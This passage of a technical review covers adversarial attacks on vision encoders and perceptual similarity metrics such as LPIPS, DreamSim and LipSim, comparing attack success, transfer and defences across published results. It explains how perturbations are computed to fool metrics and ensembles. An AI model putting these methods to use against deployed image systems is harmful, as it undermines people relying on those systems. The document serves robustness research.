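In every row, the classifier attack damaged retrieval, but attacking the embedding directly damaged it more. Zheng and colleagues say the classifier attack damages retrieval because changing the label requires changing the embedding, as in the worked example. They say it does less damage because the people pictured were not among the training identities. The attack pushes the embedding away from the training identity that the head scores as most likely, which is only a rough stand-in for the person in the picture.

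The classifier attack in the last row lowered the system's precision by about a third, so Bai and colleagues go too far in concluding that such an attack does not effectively corrupt the distances. Its relative efficiency is low mainly because their direct attack, which used the queries themselves, was much stronger than the one in the first row. The classifier attacks in the two papers are comparable. Zheng and colleagues lowered mAP from 70.3 to 43.0 with 4 steps, and Bai and colleagues lowered it from 77.5 to 52.9 with 5 steps.

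The results also depend on the classifier attack. On the stronger retrieval model, with a budget of 16 steps, the iterative attack reduced mAP to 52.1, while the one-step fast gradient sign method reduced it to 24.4, close to the feature attack's 21.5. The paper doesn't explain why the simpler attack did so much better. On the first model, with a budget of 2 steps, the classifier attacks were at least as damaging as the feature attack. *U-Turn* (2023), the journal version of the work, covers five retrieval datasets and reports that the feature attack consistently succeeded more often than classifier attacks.

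Zheng and colleagues also tested a feature attack on a CIFAR10 classifier. It was weaker than the iterative classifier attack with 2 steps, leaving 57.0% accuracy compared with 15.5%, but stronger with 8 steps, leaving 1.8% compared with 4.7%. The feature attack lowers the score of the right class without favouring any particular wrong class, so it is inefficient with few steps. If it reverses the embedding, it also reverses the sign of every class score (apart from a constant), so the right class drops from first place to last.

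The encoders behind these results learned their embeddings through the same classification task the attacker used. DINOv2 learned its embeddings without labels, and its classification head was added later. Less of its embedding may therefore serve to distinguish classes, so an attack that changes the predicted label might affect similarity less than it did in ResNet-50. The pedestrian and bird tests also count two pictures as a match when they show the same person or species, which is closer to classification than the judgments in NIGHTS are.

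### An attack on attention

*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) tested a different attack on shared encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2. Each layer of a vision transformer computes an attention matrix, which determines how much each image patch draws on every other patch. The attack alters an image so that its last-layer attention matrix overlaps less with the original one and its embedding moves away from the original embedding. It needs no labels or captions.

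Silva and colleagues tested CLIP on retrieval between photographs and captions from the COCO dataset, with a budget of 2 steps. For 99.8% of altered images, the closest caption was wrong. When the team used a caption to search the altered images, the right image did not come first in 99.4% of cases. Both rates include any cases that CLIP would have got wrong without an attack. Such cases affect the top-ten results less, but the right caption was still missing from the top ten in 99.3% of cases and the right image in 98.1%.

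These tests compare images with text, so they don't measure image similarity. They more closely resemble how CLIP labels images, but with thousands of captions instead of a few class names. Silva and colleagues, too, used a feature attack for retrieval and did not test a classifier's perturbations on that task. Attacking the embedding alone was about as effective as the combined attack, so attacking attention as well added little on this task.

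Adding attention to the attack helped more on tasks that depend on where things are. On DINOv2 ViT-S with a budget of 8 steps, the embedding attack alone did about 96% as much damage as a direct attack to segmentation, but only 45% as much to depth estimation, which predicts how far each pixel is from the camera. On ViT-B, the figure for depth was 27%, and adding attention raised it to 39%. (These percentages again use the formula for relative efficiency.) Even a feature attack therefore doesn't harm every task equally, and Pulfer and colleagues didn't compare their attacks on the tasks that it harms least.

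### Fine-tuned copies and DreamSim

Many systems use a fine-tuned copy of a public encoder, so an attacker may have the original but not the copy. Pulfer and colleagues tested this case with three encoders. The third, MSN, learned by matching partly hidden images to complete ones. They fine-tuned the encoders on ImageNet in two ways. Full fine-tuning changed all the weights, while LoRA added rank-8 corrections to some of the matrices in the attention layers. They then computed perturbations on the public originals and measured the copies' accuracy on ImageNette.

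| Encoder | Attack | Original | LoRA copy | Fully fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Feature | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| DINOv2 | Classification | 4.4 | 5.0 | 92.0 |
| MAE | Feature | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MAE | Classification | 5.9 | 6.1 | 77.1 |
| MSN | Feature | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |
| MSN | Classification | 5.1 | 6.0 | 75.7 |

LoRA gave almost no protection. The classification attack stayed nearly as strong, even though the copies had different heads as well as modified encoders. Full fine-tuning prevented most of the damage. The paper doesn't give the copies' accuracy on unaltered images, but a DINOv2 copy that scores 92% under attack can have lost at most 8 percentage points.

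DreamSim's developers made it by LoRA-tuning public encoders, so it may inherit their weaknesses. This is an inference, since Pulfer and colleagues did not test DreamSim and tuned their copies for classification rather than similarity. DreamSim also combines several encoders, so fooling one may not be enough. For example, if it joined three embeddings of equal length and an attacker turned one to a right angle with its original without changing the other two, the cosine similarity between the original and altered combined embeddings would fall only from 1 to 0.67. An attacker who knew which public encoders DreamSim uses could get around this by attacking all of them together.

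### Perturbations carried to a different encoder

The perturbations transferred much less reliably between separately trained encoders. Pulfer and colleagues tested 18 encoders as both source and target at 40 dB. Transfer was somewhat more likely between encoders of different sizes trained by the same method, but it was still inconsistent, and they found no pattern that would predict it.

Attacks transferred to another encoder much better with more distortion and a better method. At 32 dB, where the typical change is 6.4 steps, the team computed feature attacks on iBOT, a relative of DINO, and tested them on DINOv2 ViT-B, which scores 90.5% on unaltered images. Plain PGD lowered DINOv2's accuracy to 85.5%. SIA, which computes gradients over randomly transformed versions of the image to avoid relying on details of one network, lowered it to 39.2%. Classification attacks did about as well,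 lowering accuracy to 83.1% with PGD and 42.1% with SIA. So the feature attack's advantage across tasks on one encoder did not carry over to other encoders.

Silva and colleagues likewise found weak transfer. Perturbations computed on a transformer version of CLIP made a CLIP model with a convolutional encoder rank the wrong caption first for only 6.4% of images. By contrast, Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, computed perturbations on two CLIP models together and found that they strongly affected DINOv2. They designed the perturbations to change the encoder's output so that a system would reject pictures from its own classes as unfamiliar. The attack worked on DINOv2 both with a linear head and with a head that labels a picture by its nearest neighbours in the embedding space. The nearest-neighbour head relies directly on similarity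 between images, so at least some perturbations computed on CLIP can disturb similarity in an encoder that was not used to compute them.

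## LPIPS: a similarity metric built from a classifier's features

LPIPS should be one of the easiest perceptual metrics for a classifier's adversarial examples to fool, because it is built from classifiers, whereas DINOv2 learned without labels. Zhang and colleagues took networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs, dropped the final layers, and used the remaining features to measure the distance between images.

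### How LPIPS computes a distance

LPIPS comes in three main versions, which use the classifiers AlexNet, VGG and SqueezeNet. All three networks consist mainly of convolutional layers. The output of such a layer is a grid of positions laid over the image, with a list of numbers at each position. Each number in the list belongs to one channel, which responds to one kind of pattern. The distance between two images takes five steps:

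1. Run both images through the network and keep the outputs of several layers (five for AlexNet and VGG).
2. At every position in every layer, scale the list of channel values to length 1.
3. Subtract the second image's list from the first's at the same position.
4. Multiply each difference by a weight for its channel.
5. Square the results, add them up over the channels, average over the positions and add up over the layers.

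In symbols,

$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{i,j}\left\|w_l\odot\left(\hat y^{\,l}_{ij}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0,ij}\right)\right\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat y^{\,l}_{ij}$ and $\hat y^{\,l}_{0,ij}$ are the scaled lists of the two images at position $(i,j)$ of layer $l$, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the grid, and $w_l$ holds the channel weights.

Suppose a layer has two channels, with values (3, 4) at some position in one image and (4, 3) in the other. Scaling each pair to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which differ by 0.2 in each channel. If both weights are 1, the position contributes the sum of the squared differences, 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. This is twice the cosine distance between the two pairs, so LPIPS without weights amounts to measuring cosine distance at every position of several layers instead of once for the whole image. Lowering the second channel's weight to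 0.5 halves that channel's difference before squaring, which reduces the contribution to 0.05.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to the human judgments in BAPPS. A small extra network used the two distances in each triplet to predict which candidate people preferred, and training adjusted the weights to improve the prediction. The VGG version has only 1,472 fitted weights, and the classifier itself stays fixed. Most of the advantage over pixel-by-pixel distance comes from the classifier. Without the fitted weights, the three classifiers' features scored 67.0% to 68.9% across all the test sets, compared with about 63% for pixel distance. On the outputs of real image software, the fitted weights improved scores by only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points.

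Networks trained without class labels, by solving jigsaw puzzles or by predicting some of an image's colour channels from the others, matched human judgments about as well as classifiers did. Networks with random weights did much worse.

An attack that changes VGG's label must also change the features in its last convolutional layer, as with any shared encoder. LPIPS on VGG includes that layer, so its distance should rise too, unless the attack only rescales the lists of channel values, which step 2 undoes. The rise can be very small, as in the worked example. If the attack targets a different network from the one inside LPIPS, it need not raise the distance any more than another change of the same size would.

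### When a low score is the right answer

A similarity metric can still be right about an image that fools a classifier. If people can't see the change, the correct distance between the altered image and its original is close to zero. *AFLOW* (2023), which presents a low-noise attack on classifiers, reports distances of 0.0101 on LPIPS and 0.0204 on DISTS, another perceptual metric, and treats both as signs of good image quality. We would also expect distances this low if the attack had fooled neither metric.

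*E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019) states two conditions for a perceptual metric. The distance should be large when people see a large difference between two images, and small when they find the images similar. A small distance for a plainly visible change breaks the first condition, and a large distance for an invisible change breaks the second. To identify either error, an experimenter needs human judgments of the same images, or at least a comparison with a harmless change of equal size.

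Random noise is an informative comparison because LPIPS responds very unevenly to different changes. For a small change $v$ to an image $x$,

$$d(x,x+v)\approx \tfrac12\, v^{\top}Hv,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the distance. The eigenvalues of $H$ measure how sensitive LPIPS is in different directions, and their average gives its typical response to random noise. Kettunen and colleagues estimated these values around ten images and found that the largest eigenvalue was about 4,500 times the average. A small change in the worst direction therefore raises LPIPS about 4,500 times as much as random noise of the same l-2 size. In the least sensitive direction, which they measured on smaller images, the response was below a hundred-thousandth of the average. A classifier attack could fall anywhere in this range.

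### Classifier attacks scored by LPIPS

In *Can perceptual similarity metrics be used to compare adversarial attacks?*, Bezirganyan (2023) made this sort of controlled comparison. Bezirganyan used PGD to attack a VGG-16 classifier on photographs from ImageNette, with an l-infinity budget of 0.05, or about 13 steps out of 255. The attack changed 99% of the labels. For the control, Bezirganyan added the perturbations to randomly chosen images other than the ones they were made for. These shuffled perturbations were about as large as the originals but changed only 7% of the labels.

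Bezirganyan then computed LPIPS distances from the original photographs to successful adversarial images and to control images that kept the right label. The table gives the gap between the two sets of distances, roughly the average amount one set would have to shift to match the other. The last two rows are for Wasserstein attacks, which limit how much brightness moves between pixels and how far, instead of limiting the change to each pixel value.

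| Attack on VGG-16 | LPIPS on VGG-16 | LPIPS on AlexNet | LPIPS on SqueezeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.181 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Wasserstein, Frank-Wolfe method | – | 0.157 | 0.181 |
| Wasserstein, improved image method | – | 0.513 | 0.259 |

The PGD row is the clearest evidence that a classifier attack can mislead LPIPS. When the metric used the attacked network's own features, adversarial images tended to score higher than control images with equally large perturbations. The shift was 0.181, on scores that ranged up to about 0.6. When the features came from AlexNet or SqueezeNet, the shift almost disappeared. (The SqueezeNet value assumes that a mislabelled plot in the paper shows that network. The paper also names VGG-11 as the target in one place, but VGG-16 everywhere else.)

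Attacking LPIPS directly with the same budget moves its AlexNet version much further. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) searched for perturbations that changed the metric's features as much as possible, and obtained LPIPS distances above 0.5 for nearly all the ImageNet photographs they attacked. In Bezirganyan's PGD experiment, distances on AlexNet stayed below about 0.2. The two papers may compute LPIPS slightly differently, but the gap suggests that the attack on VGG-16 mostly missed the kinds of perturbation to which AlexNet's features are most sensitive.

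Bezirganyan concludes from the last two rows that Wasserstein attacks transfer well to LPIPS, but the paper's own examples undermine that conclusion. With the improved image method, the adversarial images formed two groups. Those with LPIPS distances under 0.2 looked almost identical to their originals, while those with higher distances had very noticeable changes. LPIPS therefore gave the visibly altered images higher distances, as it should. With a far smaller budget, the adversarial images had lower distances than the controls, but the gap was still 0.194 because this measure doesn't record which set of distances is higher. The control is also weaker for these attacks, because a change that moves brightness along the edges of one image may leave obvious marks when added to another.

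In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) compared LPIPS with human judgments of adversarial images. They computed seven kinds of attack against classifiers, each at three strengths. Five of the attacks did not use LPIPS. These changed colour values within an l-infinity or l-2 limit, altered the image's JPEG coding, warped the image or recoloured it. Participants saw the original and the altered image for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and said whether the two were the same. The team collected 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, and participants answered "different" for only 4.1% of the pairs that were identical.

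The mean AlexNet distance for each attack correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed the change. So LPIPS was not fooled on average, because it gave larger distances to attacks that were easier to see. This agrees with Bezirganyan's near-zero result for PGD on AlexNet. However, averages can correlate well even when the distances for single images are badly wrong, and the correlation would be the same if every distance were too high by the same amount. Each attacked classifier had also been adversarially trained against the attack used on it, so perturbations computed on ordinary classifiers might behave differently.

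More recent attack papers report LPIPS without human judgments or a noise control. *DASH*, a 2026 paper on combining several attacks into one, reports these results for a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR10. The first four attacks only query the classifier and do not include LPIPS in their objective. DASH combines them and tries to keep SSIM high. SSIM is an older similarity index that compares brightness, contrast and structure.

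| Attack | Labels changed | LPIPS | SSIM (higher is more alike) | FID (lower is more alike) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign Flip | 95.3% | 0.0025 | 93.9 | 57.6 |
| RayS | 94.8% | 0.0109 | 94.8 | 30.1 |
| Square | 89.2% | 0.0160 | 95.2 | 34.5 |
| Sign Hunter | 85.0% | 0.0175 | 94.8 | 34.4 |
| DASH | 97.8% | 0.0107 | 95.9 | 30.1 |

All five attacks changed most of the labels while LPIPS stayed below 0.02, so fooling a classifier doesn't require a large LPIPS distance. Sign Flip altered its images the least of the five attacks according to LPIPS, but the most according to SSIM and FID. FID compares whole sets of images using the features of another classifier, Inception-v3. The rankings conflict in the same way when the target is a vision transformer. SSIM and FID may be too sensitive to changes people can't see, or LPIPS may miss visible ones. The paper doesn't report human judgments that would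 settle this.

*DASH* also replaced SSIM with LPIPS in the attack's objective, this time against a robust CIFAR-100 classifier. The mean LPIPS distance rose slightly, from 0.0139 to 0.0155. Including LPIPS in an attack's objective therefore doesn't guarantee a lower LPIPS distance than leaving it out.

No comparable measurement is known for newer embeddings, so it remains unclear whether an ordinary ImageNet classifier's adversarial examples raise DreamSim's distance, or the cosine distance in CLIP or DINO, by more than random noise of equal size. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari and colleagues attacked DreamSim directly, and Zheng and Bai's retrieval experiments used ResNet-50 encoders trained on classification.

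### Attacks that limit LPIPS on purpose

Laidlaw and colleagues didn't only use LPIPS to score finished attacks. They also proposed it as the perturbation budget, in place of an l-infinity or l-2 limit. Under their "neural perceptual threat model", the attacker may make any change that alters the label, as long as the LPIPS distance from the original stays below a bound:

$$f(\tilde x)\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad d(x,\tilde x)=\|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\|_2\le\epsilon.$$

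Here $\phi(x)$ is the vector formed by joining the scaled features of all the layers. This version omits the fitted weights and takes the square root of the usual sum, so its distances are not interchangeable with those from the standard formula.

Their first attack, Perceptual PGD, repeatedly looks for the small step $\delta$ that raises the classifier's loss the most for a given movement of the LPIPS features. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss and $J$ is the Jacobian of $\phi$, the best step satisfies

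$$\delta \propto (J^{\top}J)^{-1}g.$$

An ordinary l-2 attack would follow $g$ itself. Multiplying by the inverse of $J^{\top}J$ strengthens the pixel patterns that barely move the LPIPS features and weakens those that move them a lot. The attack therefore searches for changes that affect the label much more than the LPIPS distance, as in the worked example with the cat/dog and day/night directions. If a step takes the image outside the bound, the attack pulls it back. The second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, instead subtracts a penalty from its objective whenever the distance exceeds the bound, and adjusts the size of the penalty as it runs.

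The network inside LPIPS can be the attacked classifier itself or a separate one. For their main tests, Laidlaw and colleagues used AlexNet to limit the LPIPS distance and attacked ResNet-50 classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes. The Lagrangian attack lowered the accuracy of an ordinary classifier from 89.1% to zero and that of the most resistant one to 2.4%. An attacker can thus make these classifiers mislabel nearly every image while keeping the AlexNet distance small. But the attacks were designed to keep that distance small, so their low LPIPS scores are not evidence against transfer. An unrestricted classifier attack might still have raised the distance.

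The team then used these attacks for adversarial training. They tested the resulting classifiers on the 100 ImageNet classes against an attacker who could choose, for each image, among the five attacks that don't use LPIPS. Accuracy was 32.5% when the LPIPS features came from the classifier being trained and 25.5% when they came from a separate AlexNet. Classifiers trained against l-2 and l-infinity perturbations scored 12.3% and 0.5%, respectively. The two classifiers trained with LPIPS attacks had not trained on any of the five test attacks, and their accuracy on unaltered images was 72.6% and 75.7%, respectively. AlexNet's features were thus good enough to set a useful limit on perturbations during training, even though direct attacks on LPIPS succeed easily.

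### Direct attacks and transfer between metrics

In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) ran an early systematic comparison of perceptual metrics under attack. They used the two-alternative test and kept only the 12,227 BAPPS triplets on which all five human judges had agreed. They altered the candidate closer to the reference, rather than the reference itself, and counted a success when the metric switched to the other candidate. Their PGD attack ran for up to 30 steps and could change each colour value by just under 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

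LPIPS on AlexNet initially agreed with people on 11,303 triplets, and PGD flipped 78% of those answers. DISTS, which makes its network features less sensitive to exact positions, started with nearly as many correct answers, but PGD flipped only 21% of them. PGD flipped 24% of the correct answers from plain pixel distance, so even a metric without a neural network is easy to flip on some of these triplets. The advantage of DISTS shrank when Ghildyal and Liu used a different attack, which changed just one pixel of the candidate. Under that attack, DISTS lost 67% of its correct answers and LPIPS lost 82%.

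Because BAPPS patches are small, a smaller experiment also tested images from the PieAPP dataset at two sizes. PGD flipped 85% of LPIPS's correct answers at 64 by 64 pixels and 73% at 256 by 256. For DISTS, the rates were 12% and 4%. The larger images were somewhat harder to attack, but LPIPS was still highly vulnerable.

Ghildyal and Liu also tested whether images that fool LPIPS fool other metrics. They warped the closer candidate slightly, by moving pixels instead of changing their values, until LPIPS on AlexNet changed its answer. This worked on 4,658 triplets. They discarded those where the average pixel change was too large or the warping might be visible, which left 2,726. They tried those images on other metrics, as they were and with 10 or 20 additional PGD steps against LPIPS. They also tested PGD without warping. The table shows the share of each metric's correct answers that flipped.

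| Metric under test | Warping only | 20 PGD steps only | Warping and 20 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW-SSIM | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| LPIPS on SqueezeNet | 5% | 26% | 35% |
| LPIPS on VGG | 6% | 35% | 43% |
| DISTS | 6% | 24% | 33% |
| E-LPIPS | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| PIM-5 | 31% | 34% | 39% |

Across the metrics tested, warping alone flipped 2% to 31% of answers, and the combined attack flipped 10% to 43%. CW-SSIM, a variant of SSIM that tolerates small shifts, was the least affected. PIM, a metric trained on consecutive video frames, was the most vulnerable to warping. The VGG version of LPIPS was the most vulnerable to PGD, as would be expected if it shares fragile features with the AlexNet version.

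These rates probably overstate how well such attacks transfer on an arbitrary triplet. The test used only triplets where an almost invisible warp had already fooled LPIPS, so many of them may have had small margins on other metrics too. The DISTS results support this. PGD against LPIPS flipped 24% of DISTS's answers on the selected triplets, while a direct attack on DISTS with more steps and a larger budget flipped only 21% on the full set. An attack made against another metric should normally flip fewer answers than a direct one, so the selected triplets were probably easier to flip.

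The experiment tested transfer from one similarity metric to another, so it doesn't show that adversarial examples for an AlexNet classifier would have the same effect, even though LPIPS uses that classifier's features. The attacker optimised the distance across several layers, while a classifier attack optimises only the final label.

### Averaging over random transformations

Kettunen and colleagues built E-LPIPS to be harder to attack. Before each comparison, it applies the same random transformation $T$ to both images, and it averages the distance over many such transformations:

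$$d_{\text{E-LPIPS}}(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\left[d_{\text{LPIPS}}(T(x),T(y))\right].$$

The transformations shift, mirror, rotate and shrink the images, change their brightness and swap their colour channels. E-LPIPS also uses the input pixels and every convolutional layer, randomly switches off 1% of the features, and replaces some of the operations that keep only the largest value in a small area.

They tested the metric with two direct attacks, both with full knowledge of the defence. One pulled a photograph towards an unrelated picture while keeping its distance from the original, as measured by the metric under attack, no larger than that of a slightly noisy copy. The attacker could move about 16 times as far in l-2 distance as the noisy copy against LPIPS on VGG, but only 3 times as far against E-LPIPS. This ratio fell at every stage when they added the changes one group at a time, so no single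 transformation accounts for the improvement.

The other attack barely changed a picture while pushing its measured distance from the original as high as possible. On the VGG version of LPIPS, that distance reached 3.1 times the average between different photographs in the dataset. E-LPIPS resisted much better, but the distance still reached 0.63 times the average, with changes that were easier to see than those in the attacks on LPIPS. E-LPIPS matched human judgments about as well as LPIPS, scoring 69.2% on BAPPS, between LPIPS on VGG (68.7%) and on SqueezeNet (70.1%).

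Random transformations had already failed to make classifiers robust, which Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues cite as a reason to doubt E-LPIPS. Kettunen and colleagues argue that metrics are different, because an attacker must modify features throughout the network, while an attack on a classifier only has to change the output. This argument fits their first attack well, because hiding a large change requires keeping the features similar in every layer at once. It fits the second attack less well, because LPIPS adds up the layers, so a large change in any one of them raises the total.

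Ghildyal and Liu's results are a further reason for caution. Warped images that fooled ordinary LPIPS also flipped 21% of E-LPIPS's correct answers, compared with 5% for LPIPS on SqueezeNet and 6% for LPIPS on VGG. Some of those flips might be random, because E-LPIPS gives slightly different distances each time unless the user averages over many transformations. Kettunen and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 300 transformations for precise results.

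### Adversarial training of LPIPS

R-LPIPS uses adversarial training instead. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues kept the AlexNet version's formula but refitted its channel weights on triplets in which an attacker had altered one candidate:

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\; \ell\left[g_\theta\big(d_w(x,x_0+\delta),\,d_w(x,x_1)\big),\,h\right].$$

In this formula, $h$ is the human answer, $g_\theta$ is the small network that predicts it from the two distances, and $\ell$ is the prediction loss. Training adjusts the channel weights, so it can reduce the influence of channels that are easy to attack.

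In the first tests, R-LPIPS distances stayed very small on the same images that had raised LPIPS distances above 0.5. They remained below 0.5 even when the team recomputed the attack against R-LPIPS itself. These results were encouraging, but the comparison depends on the scale of the metric. If adversarial training made all the weights smaller, every distance would shrink, including those between images that look different.

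The same problem affects another of the paper's results. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues used R-LPIPS instead of LPIPS to limit the image changes in Laidlaw's attacks, and kept the bound at 0.5. On CIFAR10, this lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained on LPIPS-bounded attacks from 9.8% to 0.2% under the Lagrangian attack. They present this as a stronger attack, and the changes in their example images are hard to see. But if R-LPIPS generally gives smaller distances, the same bound allows larger changes, so the comparison does not show that the attack is stronger when the changes are equally visible.

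The two-alternative test avoids most of this difficulty, because multiplying both distances by the same number doesn't change which is smaller. R-LPIPS made modest gains over LPIPS on this test. When the team altered one candidate by up to 8 steps, R-LPIPS scored between 0.7 points lower and 5.2 points higher than LPIPS, depending on the type of distortion. On distortions made by neural networks, for example, the attack lowered LPIPS from 83.5% to 70.0% and R-LPIPS from 83.0% to 75.2%.

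The attack in that test was probably weak. Ghildyal and Liu flipped 78% of the correct LPIPS answers with about half the budget, and did so on triplets where people agreed unanimously. Croce and colleagues later re-tested R-LPIPS with their own attacks, which alter the reference image:

| Dataset | No attack | l-infinity attack | l-2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIGHTS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% |
| BAPPS | 72.8% | 7.0% | 12.3% |

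All four scores under attack are well below chance, even on BAPPS, the dataset R-LPIPS was trained on. R-LPIPS may still be more robust than ordinary LPIPS, which the re-test doesn't include. But refitting the channel weights doesn't make AlexNet's features any less fragile, and there may be few robust features to give more weight to.

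## DreamSim and LipSim: attacking a similarity metric and certifying one

DreamSim replaces the small classification network inside LPIPS with three much larger encoders. It agrees with people on 96.2% of NIGHTS triplets, compared with 70.7% for LPIPS with AlexNet, but direct attacks still defeat it almost completely. Ghazanfari and colleagues built LipSim in response. It agrees with people less often than DreamSim but has a mathematical guarantee of robustness. The guarantee holds whichever model the attacker used to compute the perturbation, so it also covers adversarial examples made for classifiers.

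### How DreamSim measures similarity

*DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) concatenates the embeddings of DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. The combined embedding has 1,792 numbers, with 768 from DINO and 512 from each of the other two. DreamSim's distance between two images is the cosine distance between their combined embeddings.

The team then tuned the encoders on NIGHTS. They made this dataset by generating 100,000 triplets with the image generator Stable Diffusion, using the same prompt for all three images in a triplet. They showed the triplets to participants over ten rounds and dropped any on which people disagreed, which left about 20,000. Removing these is one reason metrics score much higher on NIGHTS than on BAPPS.

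Tuning minimises a hinge loss. If $d_{\text{near}}$ is the distance from the reference to the candidate that people chose and $d_{\text{far}}$ is the distance to the other, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; m-(d_{\text{far}}-d_{\text{near}})\big).$$

The margin $m$ is 0.05. If the two distances are 0.30 and 0.33, the metric already picks the right candidate, but the gap is only 0.03, so the loss is 0.02 and training keeps pushing the distances apart. Once the gap reaches 0.05, the triplet no longer affects training.

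LoRA tuning changed about 0.67% of each encoder's parameters and raised the metric's agreement with human judgments from 90.8% to 96.2%. It also improved agreement on BAPPS but reduced it on THINGS, a dataset of judgments about which objects belong together. Tuning therefore seems to have made the metric respond more to how a picture looks and less to what kind of object it shows.

### Direct attacks on DreamSim

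Ghazanfari and colleagues attacked the reference images in NIGHTS with APGD. They also attacked three metrics that each use a single tuned encoder. The table shows robust accuracy at four l-2 budgets.

| l-2 budget | DreamSim | DINO | OpenCLIP | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.16% | 94.52% | 95.45% | 93.91% |
| 0.5 | 46.27% | 81.91% | 72.31% | 29.93% |
| 1.0 | 16.66% | 59.04% | 42.32% | 8.44% |
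| 2.0 | 0.93% | 19.29% | 11.84% | 1.20% |
| 3.0 | 0.93% | 6.35% | 3.28% | 0.27% |

These changes are very small. In a 224 by 224 image, a budget of 0.5 allows an average change of about a third of a brightness step per colour value, and a budget of 2.0 allows about 1.3 steps. At 2.0, DreamSim gives the wrong answer on more than 99% of triplets. Saving the altered image as an ordinary file would round each value to a whole step, which could erase much of the smallest perturbations.

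Croce and colleagues repeated the l-2 attack at a budget of 3 and got nearly the same results for all four metrics, including 0.9% for DreamSim. Ghazanfari and colleagues reduced DreamSim to 2.24% and DINO to 14.91% with an l-infinity budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 steps.

A weaker attack would have made DreamSim look much safer. Ghazanfari and colleagues found that DreamSim scored 52.69% under an iterative attack with momentum at an l-2 budget of 2.0, compared with 0.93% under APGD. Increasing the momentum attack's budget from 1.0 to 2.0 barely lowered the score, which suggests that the attack was not exploiting the larger budget.

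The team also ran a feature attack on 500 ImageNet photographs. With a budget of 1.0, the attack raised the mean cosine distance between an image and its altered copy from 0 to about 0.6. The demonstration in DreamSim's code repository gives distances of 0.424 and 0.34 for its example images, so an altered copy that looks identical to its original can have a larger distance from it than a different picture does.

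All of these attacks were direct, so they don't show whether a classifier's adversarial examples would fool DreamSim.

Fu and colleagues made each NIGHTS triplet from a single prompt, so its three images normally show the same kind of object. This is one reason to expect weaker effects from a classifier attack. An attack that makes a classifier label a dog as a cat may move the reference away from both candidates without favouring either, as with the day/night pair in the constructed example.

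A classifier attack might change DreamSim's distances more than its answers in the two-alternative test, because DreamSim's embeddings still separate classes well. Ghazanfari and colleagues used DreamSim to label pictures from the ten ImageNette classes by their ten nearest neighbours, with 99.03% accuracy. To change such a label, a perturbation would have to move the picture's embedding closer to those of another class.

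### Joining encoders did not add robustness

DreamSim was less robust than DINO or OpenCLIP alone, even though it combines both with CLIP. At a budget of 0.5, its robust accuracy was 46.27%, compared with 81.91% for DINO and 72.31% for OpenCLIP. It did better than CLIP at that budget, but it stayed below DINO and OpenCLIP at every larger one.

The ensemble didn't gain much ordinary accuracy either. Fu and colleagues report 95.5% for OpenCLIP alone, within the range of 95.1% to 96.3% from five training runs of the full ensemble. The single-encoder versions also run about three times as fast.

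The way DreamSim combines its encoders may explain the weakness. If the three embeddings have equal length, the cosine similarity of the joined embeddings is the average of the three separate similarities. Suppose each encoder gives the right candidate a similarity score 0.10 higher than the wrong one. An attack lowers that lead by 0.40 for CLIP and by 0.02 for each of the other two, leaving leads of -0.30, 0.08 and 0.08. The average is about -0.05, so the ensemble picks the wrong candidate even though two encoders still score the right one higher. A majority vote would have given the right answer, although an attacker who knew about the vote could try to fool two encoders.

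The same thing happens to the embedding itself. Let $L_i$ be the furthest that a small perturbation can move encoder $i$'s unit-length embedding, per unit of perturbation. If we join three such embeddings and rescale the result to length 1, the corresponding value $L$ for the ensemble satisfies

$$\frac{\max_i L_i}{\sqrt 3}\;\le\; L \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{L_1^2+L_2^2+L_3^2}{3}}.$$

$L$ reaches its upper limit when all three encoders are most sensitive to the same pixel pattern. If the encoders' sensitivities are 1, 1 and 4, $L$ lies between 2.31 and 2.45. The ensemble is then less sensitive than its most sensitive encoder but more than twice as sensitive as the other two. This pattern resembles the results at 0.5.

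Embedding length could make this worse. *DreamSim (ensemble)*, bigshanedogg's republication of the model in another format, matched the original up to rounding error on 1,000 images. This version joins the embeddings before normalising them, so an encoder with longer embeddings has more influence on the distance. An attacker might also be able to give one encoder more weight by lengthening its embedding, which wouldn't affect the cosine distance if that encoder were used alone. None of these papers reports the lengths, so it's unclear how much this matters in practice.

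The comparison in the table also doesn't isolate the effect of joining encoders. The scores without an attack match those of the single-encoder versions that Fu and colleagues released, which were tuned separately from the encoders inside DreamSim. The single CLIP and OpenCLIP models also divide the image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels, while DreamSim's encoders use 16 by 16. Attacking each of DreamSim's own encoders separately would show more directly how much robustness the ensemble loses or gains.

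### LipSim: a network that cannot amplify a change

LipSim uses a different kind of encoder, designed so that a small change in the image can't produce a larger change in the embedding. A function $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz if, for every image $x$ and every perturbation $\delta$,

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\;\le\;L\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

In a 1-Lipschitz network, $L$ is 1, so a perturbation of l-2 size 0.2 moves the embedding by at most 0.2. A network made only of 1-Lipschitz layers is also 1-Lipschitz, because no layer can enlarge the change it receives.

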